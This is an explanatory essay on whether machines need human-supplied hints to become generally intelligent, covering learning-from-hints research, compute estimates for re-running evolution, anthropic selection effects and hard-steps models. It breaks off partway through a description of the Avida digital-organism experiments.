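# Can AI Become Intelligent Without Human Hints? The Hypothesis and the Comparison with Human Evolution

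## The hypothesis and what counts as a hint

AI researchers disagree about how much help a machine would need to become generally intelligent, meaning competent across many unfamiliar tasks. Some think people would have to supply part of the answer, for instance through worked examples, intermediate goals, built-in structure or a carefully designed environment. Others think experience and a measure of success would be enough.

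Daniel Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, made an early case for human help. Hillis was a computer scientist who had co-founded Thinking Machines, whose Connection Machine ran 65,536 processors at once, so he had first-hand experience of large collections of simple parts. Interactions between simple parts can produce surprisingly complex patterns, which scientists call emergent. A snowflake, for example, gets its intricate shape from the way neighbouring water molecules interact. Hillis wrote that it would be convenient if thought emerged in the same way from enough connected artificial neurons, because an engineer could then build a mind without first understanding one. He found the idea seductive but useless as a plan, because the concept of emergence gives no guidance on how to construct the system and no insight into why it would work. He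 was objecting to emergence as a method, and did not try to prove that a large enough network could never begin to think by itself.

Hillis offered a parable about human origins, which he wanted people to read "as a story, not as a theory". In it, upright apes living two and a half million years ago had roughly the minds of chimpanzees and a habit of imitating one another's sounds. They repeated some strings of sound, which Hillis calls songs, more often than others, so the catchy ones spread and combined while the rest died out. At first the songs did nothing for the apes. Then certain songs became attached to particular moods or activities, and an ape that listened could work out that another had found food or was about to attack. Apes that were good at remembering and understanding songs now had an advantage, so the apes evolved bigger brains and perhaps matured later, which gave them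 more time to learn. Human intelligence, in this story, depends on both a brain that can hold songs and the songs themselves, which grew into knowledge, customs and ways of thinking.

Hillis guessed that an emergent network, like the ape, would only provide a place where intelligence could grow. It "would need to be inoculated with human knowledge", which he imagined would be rather like teaching a child. Since people seem to commit no more than a few bits per second to long-term memory, he estimated that a humanlike machine would need about a billion bits of storage (some 125 megabytes), give or take a factor of a hundred.

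The parable supports a weaker conclusion than this one. Nobody composed the songs, which arose among the apes through copying and competition. Taken at face value, the story implies that intelligence depends on having a culture. Hillis gave no argument that the songs had to be human, so the story leaves open whether a population of machines could develop a culture of its own.

### How learners improve

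Whether a learner needs hints depends partly on how it learns, and four processes matter here.

Gradient descent is the main training method in modern machine learning. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which *Machines That Learn from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1995) compares to the knobs and dials of a machine. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and uses calculus to find which small change to each parameter would shrink the error. It then applies the update θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error and η for the size of the step, and repeats the process. The method depends on the local slope of the error, so it cannot make progress where there is no slope, and it can get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best.

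In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, gradient descent trains a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text mostly written by people. Thomas (2026), in *How an LLM becomes more coherent as we train it*, saved copies of a small model during training and had each continue "Every effort moves you". After 617 updates, or about 61 million tokens, the model produced little more than scattered common words. After 2,468 updates, it gave the sensible continuation "to a different country".

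In reinforcement learning nobody provides right outputs. The learner tries things, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. The trouble starts when the reward is sparse, meaning so rare that a learner acting at random almost never gets it. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method for training language models on problems with checkable answers. The model makes G attempts at a problem, a checker marks each right or wrong, and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from and the update is zero. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a group with both successes and failures is

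$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G,$$

which is close to Gp when p is small. Take groups of eight. At even odds, more than 99% of groups carry a signal. At one success in ten thousand attempts, fewer than one group in a thousand does, and at one in a billion the learner would wait through roughly 125 million groups.

Natural selection uses neither slopes nor marks. Individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and variants that suit their surroundings leave more offspring. Hillis tried an artificial version in which the genetic material of simulated individuals served as programs for sorting numbers. He made survival depend on how accurately and efficiently each program sorted, and let the survivors mix their material with occasional mutations. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands had evolved very efficient sorting programs, and Hillis admitted that he did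 not understand in detail how they worked. This is undirected search, meaning trial and error through variation and selection, where nobody marks the steps towards the ability. But Hillis still supplied most of the idea of sorting when he decided that a program would be a pattern of comparisons and exchanges.

### What a hint is

The sorting example shows why "hint" needs a definition. *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) gives a precise one. Let f be the function a machine is trying to learn, such as the rule that labels a picture "tree" or "not a tree". A hint is a property that f is known to have. Formally, it is a set of functions that includes f, so the learner can ignore every function outside the set.

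A hint can rule out most of the candidate functions before the learner sees a single example. There are 256 possible functions from three bits to one bit. If the learner is told that the order of the bits makes no difference, the output can depend only on the number of ones, from zero to three, and 16 functions remain. With ten bits, the same hint cuts the candidates from 2<sup>1024</sup> to 2,048.

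Abu-Mostafa put a hint into training by turning it into an error that gradient descent can reduce. If the hint is that the target function f is odd, so that f(−x) = −f(x), the trainer picks any x and penalises the current guess g by (g(x) + g(−x))². The trainer can make as many of these checks as he likes without knowing f(x).

Abu-Mostafa's group at Caltech tried a hint of this sort on currency markets. If a pattern in the dollar's price history against a foreign currency predicts a movement, the same pattern in the foreign currency's history should predict the same movement in that currency. Abu-Mostafa reported that adding this symmetry raised trading profits in all four markets tested. In the controls, performance with random information in place of the hint was about the same as with no hint, and a deliberately false hint quickly made it worse. So the gain came from what the hint contained,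 not from the extra training material.

Even a weak hint can help. In *Monotonicity Hints*, Sill and Abu-Mostafa trained networks to predict which credit-card applicants would default, using 666 real cases and six features whose meanings the data's owners had kept confidential. The hint was only that the predicted risk should either always rise or always fall as each feature increased, and the researchers had to work out the direction from the data. Over 200 random splits of the cases, the network with the hint misjudged 21.8% of new applicants, compared with 23.4% for the same network trained without the hint and stopped early to prevent memorisation.

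The definition needs two changes to apply to general intelligence. First, nobody can write down the function f that a generally intelligent machine should compute, so a teacher cannot list its properties. A hint must therefore be any information about a good solution that a learner receives beyond raw experience and a final measure of success. Second, the definition should allow examples to count as hints. The review article *Hints* (1995) reserves the word for properties known independently of the training examples, whereas Abu-Mostafa's 1992 paper counts the examples themselves as one hint among others. The wider usage fits better here because a film of a person carrying a cup safely contains much of the solution, while a robot's own recording of dropping the cup is raw experience.

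### Five kinds of hint

Examples are the most familiar kind: a bank hands over the files of past customers along with a record of who repaid.

Built-in structure narrows the search before any data arrive. A tree is still a tree wherever it appears in a picture, and a designer can wire a network so that shifting the picture cannot change its answer. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner favor some solutions over others before it sees data, and every learner has one.

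Intermediate rewards mark progress toward the goal. Suppose eight of a hundred switches matter, and the right answer is whether an odd number of those eight are on. Computer scientists call this a parity problem. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes how to break such a problem into a tree. Combining the eight switches in pairs gives four results, combining those gives two, and combining the two gives the answer, so no step involves more than two bits. A trainer who marks every intermediate result reveals which switches matter. Abu-Mostafa's term "catalytic hint" covers a similar case. As *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation* explains, the trainer explicitly tells a network to learn a feature that is useful for the main task.

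The choice of environment can help a learner without revealing any answers. One common remedy for the stalled training that Liao and colleagues analysed is to replace problems on which every attempt fails, which shifts training towards easier problems. The learner gets no information about how to solve any problem, but someone has arranged its environment so that it can succeed. Hints built into the learning environment, including staged rewards and a curriculum that runs from easy to hard, are called scaffolding.

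The choice of search method is the easiest kind of hint to overlook. Someone who suspects that the hidden rule about the switches is a parity can treat each example as an equation and have a computer solve the equations together in moments. Gradient descent, without feedback on intermediate results, doesn't find the rule in any reasonable time. Both methods use the same examples, so the extra knowledge comes from the choice of method.

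### Who supplies the hints

Human designers are the obvious source of hints in all these cases, but evolution and culture could also supply them. Sterrett's *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence* points to a 1948 report in which the mathematician Alan Turing distinguished three kinds of search: by brains, by natural selection among combinations of genes, and by "the human community as a whole" for new techniques. A later learner can start from the results of each kind of search.

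Evolution gives animals innate knowledge, meaning abilities and expectations they did not learn from experience. In Nautilus' *Why AI Needs a Genome*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador points out that a fly's DNA encodes the instructions for dodging a swatter, so the fly does not learn to do it. Evolution therefore appears on both sides of the dispute. It gives a newborn animal hints, but evolution as a whole is also a search, and one may ask what hints that search had.

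Culture supplies whatever individuals pass on by imitation, teaching or language. Turing imagined a wolf that acquires a human cortex by mutation. He saw little reason to think it would do better than other wolves, unless it lived in a small community that already had speech and could hand information down the generations. He called this speculative. Hillis's similar example of apes came forty years later. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that any powerful enough learner exposed to language, biological or artificial, picks up a compressed model of the world that earlier speakers built. Pretraining takes the place of evolution for a model, but the material it supplies, on an enormous scale, comes from culture. In a 2025 text that MarketNews reposted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it spares a model from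 starting from scratch.

In recent systems, it is harder to tell who or what supplies the hints. In *AutoScaffold*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had one language model watch another in training, diagnose its failures and write hints for it, with no human intervention during the run. Liao and colleagues had the learner write its own hints by condensing reference solutions from a different language model. No person wrote any of these hints, but the models that wrote them had learned from human text, so we can't conclude that the hints were free of human knowledge.

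### Three versions of the hypothesis

"Machines need hints" can mean at least three things, and evidence that sinks one version may leave another untouched.

The mildest version is that hints make learning faster or better. Evidence against it would be that learners with relevant hints generally do no better than learners with no hints or random ones. The currency and credit-card experiments support this version, as does AutoScaffold. Its student model's success rate on simulated household tasks was 7.2 percentage points higher than that of a model trained with the same reinforcement learning but no hints, although the researchers removed all hints before testing. But when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed, previously published collection of skills as the hints, the student scored 8.1 points below the model trained without hints. Hardly anyone would dispute that hints help if they suit the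 learner, but this does not imply that hints are necessary.

A much stronger claim is that general capability is out of practical reach without hints. Yoshua Bengio's guided learning hypothesis is a claim of this kind. A system that became competent across many unfamiliar tasks without hints, using a practical amount of resources, would be evidence against it. Mastery of a single game without hints would be weaker evidence.

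Mathematicians have proved a claim of this form for at least one narrow task, learning the parity of a hidden subset of bits. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that without marks for intermediate steps, any neural network whose gradients stay within a modest bound needs a number of gradient-descent steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem before it does noticeably better than guessing. Because different parities are uncorrelated, a learner that has found seven of the eight relevant bits scores no better than one that has found none, so partial progress gives gradient descent no direction to follow. The paper also proves that a network can learn the task when the intermediate steps are marked.

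The main question is how far this carries over to general intelligence. If partial progress towards the abilities that make up intelligence is rewarded, a search without hints can improve step by step, and more computation will take it further. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods beat built-in human knowledge in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. If intelligence is more like parity, cheaper computation hardly helps, because each doubling lets the search handle only a fixed number of extra bits. Experiments with language models show some of both patterns. Liao and colleagues selected 4,500 problems that a model had never solved in earlier training. Practising on these without hints barely improved the model and, as training went on, made it worse, because it over-adapted to the few problems it could solve. Hints of any strength helped. But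 the model had already been pretrained, so the experiment removed one hint from a learner that had absorbed many others.

The most extreme version of the hypothesis is that general intelligence is impossible without hints. One clear counterexample would refute it. The parity theorem does not prove it even for parity, because an exponential number of steps is still finite, and because, as *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) notes, faster algorithms exist for a learner that may manipulate the data freely. Taken literally, the claim is probably false. Turing observed that programs can be matched one to one with the whole numbers. If some program is generally intelligent, and a final test can recognise it, then a machine that counts upwards and tests each program in turn will eventually reach it. The search might take far longer than the age of the universe,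 so it is no practical help to an engineer, but it means that a defender of hints has to address how much computation is needed without them.

The opponents' best argument is that variation and selection produced human intelligence from organisms that had none. Nobody showed those organisms examples, rewarded them for steps towards intelligence, or knew what intelligence was. A process with no teacher and no foresight has therefore already done what should be impossible if the hypothesis is true, and a machine that searches in the same way, only faster, should be able to do it again. Sutton and David Silver, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, have each founded or co-founded a company to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of from human data. The argument from evolution looks decisive against the claim that intelligence without hints is impossible, but its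 force against the claim that it is out of practical reach depends on how long the search took, how lucky it was, and how much the Earth itself supplied.

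## Human evolution: what one unguided success shows

The argument from evolution has three steps. Blind variation and selection produced human intelligence. Engineers can run a similar or better process on computers. Therefore, general capability can arise in a machine without anyone supplying the answer.

The premise that unguided natural selection produced human intelligence is very secure, although selection produced the brain, and much of what people do with their brains also depends on culture. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this premise to answer the objection that people cannot build what they do not understand. It argues that natural selection produced intelligence without understanding it, and that engineers who train networks by gradient descent have also got a long way without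 understanding it. That is right, but a process that works without understanding can still receive hints. A dog breeder who picks the cleverest puppies for thirty generations needs no theory of intelligence, but still guides the process by choosing which dogs breed, so the argument from evolution also depends on the fact that nobody guided natural selection in this way.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined the argument that engineers can create human-level intelligence because evolution did. The argument's earlier advocates wanted to show that human-level AI was feasible, with or without hints. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared it to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people flew. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence by mechanical means, people could probably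 produce it in machines before long. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. One is that the problem can't be all that difficult, given that a blind process solved it, so clever engineers will solve it by some method. The other is that engineers will run artificial evolution on computers fast enough to repeat what happened on Earth.

Only success through artificial evolution would show that hints are unnecessary. An engineer free to use any method may well use hints, and if he succeeded, we would not know whether he needed them. But anyone who relies on artificial evolution has to assume that the search is feasible and that evolution's success on Earth was not a fluke.

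### The price of running evolution again

The best-known estimate of how much computing evolution required comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when people could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six reference points from biology, which she called anchors. One of them, the evolution anchor, is the amount of computing that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history have done.

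Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation. Neurons appeared about a billion years ago, which Cotra rounds to 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. She assumes that about 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any given time. Nearly all of them were tiny, so she gives the average animal the computing power of a nematode worm, about 10<sup>4</sup> floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of two numbers) per second. The product is

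$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\times 10^{21}\ \text{animals}\times 10^{4}\ \text{operations per second}=10^{41}\ \text{operations}.$$

A billion years is closer to 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, but a factor of three hardly matters at this scale. Cotra treats the total as a soft upper limit, because if the methods people design are at least as efficient as natural selection, they should not need more computing than it used. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast.

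Current models take far less computation to train. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Cotra's evolution anchor is at least 10<sup>15</sup> times as large. Repeating a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations every second would take about 32 million years to reach it.

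Growth in computing could eventually close the gap. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the computing available for training has recently grown 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would take 27 years to grow by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>. Training methods have also become about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had assumed an annual improvement of about 30%. If artificial evolution became more efficient at the same rate, the wait would fall to under 15 years. But researchers measured that gain on today's AI systems, which learn largely from human text, so it is a poor guide to how fast a blind search would improve.

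Several assumptions could lower the estimate itself. Cotra counts all the neural activity of every worm, though most selection had little to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom mention the continuing race between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that keep recurring although they are reliably lethal. A programmer could avoid much of this waste, and could also test a candidate brain on a short task instead of simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom think such shortcuts might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they see no good basis for choosing among these numbers. If the same reductions apply to Cotra's figure, ten orders of magnitude would still leave the engineer short of computing power by a factor of 100,000, while 25 would let a home computer run the whole evolutionary search, which is hard to believe.

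Some of the proposed ways to save computing are themselves hints. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could design an environment that favours abstract reasoning, or give the evolving programs a smooth progression of increasingly hard intelligence tests. Either might save an enormous amount of computing. If engineers could not succeed without such hints, that would be evidence for the hypothesis that machines need them.

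Starting the search later has a similar drawback. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under 10<sup>7</sup>, with fewer than 10<sup>11</sup> neurons each. At 1,000 operations per neuron per second, a population of that size would have performed at most about 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> operations in the six million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. That is 500,000 times less than Cotra's total, but the search would start from an ape's brain, which someone would first have to provide.

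A better search method would reduce the computation needed without this problem. Cotra's estimates for ordinary neural networks, trained by methods like those of 2020, have medians between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>38</sup> operations, depending on how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Even the lowest median is 100,000 times as large as a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

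Other corrections raise the estimate. Cotra counts the computation in animals' brains but leaves out their environment, which a programmer would have to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several attempts to account for this and added their own energy-based estimate.

| What the estimate counts | Operations | Multiple of a 10<sup>26</sup> run |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of all nervous systems (Cotra) | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
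| Energy from the Sun, converted to computing as efficiently as a human body does it (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Energy from the Sun, converted at the physical limit of efficiency (Ege Erdil) | 10<sup>45</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| A molecular simulation of the whole Earth (a blogger, "meanderingmoose") | 10<sup>60</sup> | 10<sup>34</sup> |

The forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated that simulating an environment would take from 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> to at least 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, which would add a negligible amount to Cotra's total. The gap between his figure and 10<sup>60</sup> comes from a disagreement about how detailed a world must be for intelligence to evolve in it, which nobody knows. Robots could use the real world instead of a simulation, but evolution would then run at real-life speed, and Shulman and Bostrom think its important developments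 might take millions of years to repeat.

The amount of computation required does not refute the argument from evolution, but it makes the argument much less relevant in practice. By Cotra's estimate, a blind search like the one on Earth is infeasible for now, and the easiest ways to make it feasible involve human help.

### Why a success tells us less than it seems to

Even 10<sup>41</sup> operations might not be enough, because that figure covers only one planet, where we already know that evolution produced intelligence. Similarly, someone who interviews only lottery winners will find that every ticket won. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, in which the way observers come to see evidence limits what evidence they can see.

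Suppose there are 10<sup>24</sup> planets with life, and two hypotheses seem equally probable at first. The easy hypothesis is that intelligence arises on one in ten of these planets, and the hard hypothesis is that it arises on one in 10<sup>20</sup>. The easy hypothesis gives 10<sup>23</sup> civilisations and the hard one gives 10,000. In both cases, every civilisation finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, because there is nobody on the other planets to observe that it didn't.

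We could only have evolved on a planet where intelligence did, so Earth is not a random pick from all living planets. If it were, the evolution of intelligence here would be strong evidence for the easy hypothesis, because it would be 10<sup>19</sup> times as probable under that hypothesis as under the hard one (0.1 divided by 10<sup>−20</sup>). Philosophers have not settled how to correct for this selection effect, and Shulman and Bostrom work through the two leading answers.

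One answer, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), is that we should think of ourselves as picked by chance out of a whole class of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Every such being lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, so the probability of finding ourselves on one is 1 under either hypothesis. The odds therefore stay at one to one, and our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence is easy to evolve.

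Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), observers should also favour, other things being equal, hypotheses under which more observers exist. Strictly, only observers whose situation looks just like ours count. If we treat all the civilisations in the example as alike in this respect, the easy hypothesis gains a factor of 10<sup>23</sup> divided by 10<sup>4</sup>, or 10<sup>19</sup>, the same as in the blind draw.

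SSA is neutral here only because the example has so many planets. If there were only 10<sup>10</sup> living planets, the chance that any civilisation exists would be about one in 10<sup>10</sup> under the hard hypothesis. The existence of even one civilisation would then favour the easy hypothesis by 10<sup>10</sup> to one, under SSA as well. The claim that our evolution may have been a fluke therefore requires a universe large enough for such flukes to happen somewhere.

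SIA rescues the argument from evolution, but it has implications that many people will not want to accept. In Shulman and Bostrom's version of the hard hypothesis, only one living planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces human-level intelligence. Even if all the biological evidence favoured this hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. It seems odd to answer a biological question so firmly while relying so little on biology. SIA also implies that if there is any chance that infinitely many observers like us exist, we should be certain that they do.

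The choice matters to an engineer because the rarer success is, the more computation it should take to achieve. If a full run of evolution takes 10<sup>41</sup> operations and succeeds one time in ten, the engineer should expect to need about 10<sup>42</sup>. If it succeeds one time in 10<sup>20</sup>, the expected total is 10<sup>61</sup>. Cotra's figure is therefore an upper limit only if Earth was not extraordinarily lucky.

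### Hard steps

The timing of human evolution offers a clue to how lucky Earth was. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He saw no connection between biology and the burning of the Sun, so he thought it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it typically takes far longer than the time available, and that we are one of the rare exceptions.

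Carter traced the difficulty to a few "hard steps". His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines a hard step as one that is against the odds within the allowed time. Suppose that such a step has a small, constant chance λ of happening in any given year. The chance that it happens within t years is then about λt. If n such steps must happen in order, the chance that all of them happen within t years is proportional to t<sup>n</sup>. Now consider only the planets that complete all the steps before their habitable period T runs out. The share of these that have finished by time t is

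$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

The λs cancel out, so we can infer something from the timing about the number of hard steps, but nothing about how hard they were. Shulman and Bostrom report an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson, in which a burglar has one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the burglars who succeed. Among those burglars, a lock that would normally take a million years to pick takes about as long as one that would normally take an hour, because we never hear about anyone who took longer.

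The timing of human evolution can limit the number of hard steps. If Earth is 4.5 billion years old and would have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion, then with seven hard steps, about 21% of the planets that succeed would do so as early as Earth did. With twenty steps, the share falls to a little over 1%, and with a hundred it is about three in ten billion. So evolution cannot have depended on luck at hundreds of separate points. The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the last six million years, since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. But a single step, at any point in the history, could still have been arbitrarily improbable.

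*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that there may be no hard steps. It examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, the eukaryotic cell (a complex cell with a nucleus), multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, about 840 million years apart on average, as the model predicts. But the main reason for calling them improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, and Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for that.

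An evolutionary event may seem to have happened only once because the evidence of other cases has disappeared. The compartments that carry out photosynthesis in plant and algal cells originated when an ancient cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long believed this was the only such event, but they later recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had acquired something very similar from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. There are three known photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would never have known about them.

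Another possibility is that the first organisms to fill a niche kept others out. They can outcompete any newcomer, and they can even destroy the conditions that made their own origin possible. Life may have done this when photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, because life probably needed an oxygen-free world to begin.

Mills and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for our late arrival. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, long-term human life requires at least 53–59% of the present level of oxygen. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history so far. Low oxygen would be a good reason for intelligence to arrive late even if it was easy to evolve, and Carter had found it hard to think of such a reason.

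They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and their alternative works only if the environmental changes were themselves likely. If Earth's atmosphere gained its oxygen through a fluke, the hard step was geological rather than biological. Their paper makes the late arrival of intelligence weaker evidence that the search for it was difficult. But it gives little reason to think the search was easy, since most of its alternatives describe what could have happened, and the evidence that would settle the matter may be gone.

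### Clever birds and octopuses

Animals outside the human line offer better evidence. Selection effects guarantee that we will find whatever our own ancestors needed to become intelligent, but not that we will find clever octopuses. If octopus-like abilities were very difficult to evolve, most civilisations would find none on their planets, so under SSA the octopus is evidence about how easily those abilities evolve.

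The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors parted from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects. A captive crow called Betty, with no earlier training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists call the separate evolution of similar abilities convergent evolution.

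So the path from the first simple nervous systems to something like a crow cannot have depended on extraordinary luck in each line separately. That is a long stretch of the path to general capability, and evolution covered it without guidance. In slides on the same subject, Shulman listed three possibilities that the evidence leaves open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the level of a crow. Or the common ancestor of octopuses, crows and people may have had an unusually extensible kind of nervous system, so that all three benefited from the same luck. Or the hard step may lie between the abilities of a crow or chimpanzee and those of a human.

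The common ancestor could plausibly have had a hidden advantage. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which the common ancestor already had. The same could be true of brains. But if the luck lay in evolving neurons at all, it may not matter much to engineers, who can already build artificial ones. It would still matter if real neurons do something important that artificial ones don't.

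Nobody has found a second case of human-level intelligence, and people disagree about what that means. The blog post *Let artificial intelligence evolve?* repeats a comparison by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks human intelligence is about as improbable as the elephant's trunk. Each is an unusual trait that suited one kind of animal, though that animal might see it as the summit of evolution. Selection favours intelligence only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which include a long childhood and a brain that uses a lot of energy. But the absence of a rival species is weak evidence that such intelligence is improbable, because the first species to reach this level may prevent others from getting there. Humans have taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user and may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, though anthropologists still debate this. Mills and colleagues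 add that nearly every ability behind human technology, including using tools and passing on learned behaviour, also exists in some form in other animals.

The animal evidence therefore makes an extraordinary fluke less likely but doesn't rule it out. It also provides little information about how the gains came about, and in particular about whether a search needs intermediate abilities to be useful on their own. Experiments with simulated evolution can test this directly.

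### Writing the learning algorithm by hand

The argument so far has assumed that engineers would let a search design the mind. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Steven Byrnes (2021) instead expects people to write the learning algorithm directly. He rejects the analogy in which an outer process, such as evolution or gradient descent, designs an inner algorithm that is intelligent by itself, like a brain. In the comparison he prefers, engineers take the place of evolution. The human genome corresponds to the code they write, learning over a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained model.

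Byrnes supports this partly with the history of engineering. People who wanted machines with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, built something, and fixed what went wrong, rather than breeding thousands of generations of machines. People also designed the standard learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes thinks this makes sense because automated search works best for algorithms that need little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises a truck in a picture. A learning algorithm needs far more computation, but it rests on a few simple principles, for instance that things are often made up of other things.

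Time is another obstacle. If every candidate algorithm must first learn about the world from nothing, as a baby does, Byrnes expects a single trial to take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. A programmer would work out what had gone wrong and rewrite the code rather than wait through thousands of such trials while a blind process made small changes. A search could still adjust a few settings, but it would not get enough information to invent the algorithm.

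One commenter objected that automated searches had already discovered learning algorithms, citing a 2021 study by Co-Reyes and colleagues in which a search found temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Byrnes replied that the search had filled in one formula, containing at most 104 bits of information, inside what he guessed would be thousands of lines of human code. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a set of possible formulas that could express the known methods, so the search had a large hint in the terms used here.

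Another commenter brought up GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Nobody wrote a procedure for this, so gradient descent seems to have found a learning algorithm of sorts by itself. The commenter thought slow progress on fully automated approaches might mean that they need 10<sup>33</sup> operations instead of 10<sup>28</sup>, not that they would fail. Byrnes doubted that this kind of learning was enough for AGI, but he called his case against such systems probably the weakest link in that part of his essay. GPT-3 is an awkward example for both sides of the question of hints, because whatever learning algorithm it contains came from training on human text.

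The best reply to Byrnes is that the argument from evolution does not have to predict how people will build AI. Karnofsky defends Cotra's method on these grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Evolution shows that at least one route to intelligence exists and suggests an upper limit on the computation needed, and finding a shorter route would not undermine that limit. Byrnes could accept all of this, since he claims that people will take the shorter route.

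But the shorter route includes a hint, because a person who writes the learning algorithm supplies built-in structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find without help. The hint may be small, since Byrnes thinks the algorithm would contain general principles of learning and almost no facts about the world. He reads Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* as a warning against writing in the facts, not against writing the algorithm. If a machine built this way became generally intelligent from its own experience, that would refute the claim that people must provide examples or intermediate goals, although people would still have provided the algorithm.

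## Avida: digital organisms with and without intermediate rewards

Researchers can rerun the evolution of simulated organisms with part of the environment removed, which is impossible with human evolution. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (*Nature*, 2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used such organisms to test whether random mutation and selection can build a complex ability out of simpler ones. They ran evolution both with and without rewards for the simpler abilities, so their results also show how much a blind search can depend on those rewards.

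### Copying, errors and energy

Avida is software that hosts a population of small programs called digital organisms. Each organism is a loop of instructions from a set of 26, and it reproduces by copying itself one instruction at a time. During copying, each instruction has a 0.25% chance of changing into a different one, and each new program has a 5% chance of losing an instruction and a 5% chance of gaining one. The population lives on a grid with 3,600 places, so every newborn replaces a neighbour or its own parent.

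The researchers wrote the first organism by hand. Fifteen of its 50 instructions made it copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing, which left room for mutations. Each run began with 3,600 copies of this ancestor and lasted nearly 16,000 generations, counted at the ancestor's copying speed.

An organism used one unit of energy for every instruction it executed, so organisms with more energy ran faster and left more offspring. An organism could earn extra energy by reading in 32-bit strings and outputting the correct result of one of nine logic functions. The only logical operation in the instruction set was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. Organisms had to build the other functions from NAND, and the reward doubled with each additional NAND a function required.

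| Fewest NANDs needed | Functions | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT; NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND; OR_N (A or not B) | 4 |
| 3 | OR; AND_N (A and not B) | 8 |
| 4 | NOR (neither); XOR (exactly one) | 16 |
| 5 | EQU (both the same) | 32 |

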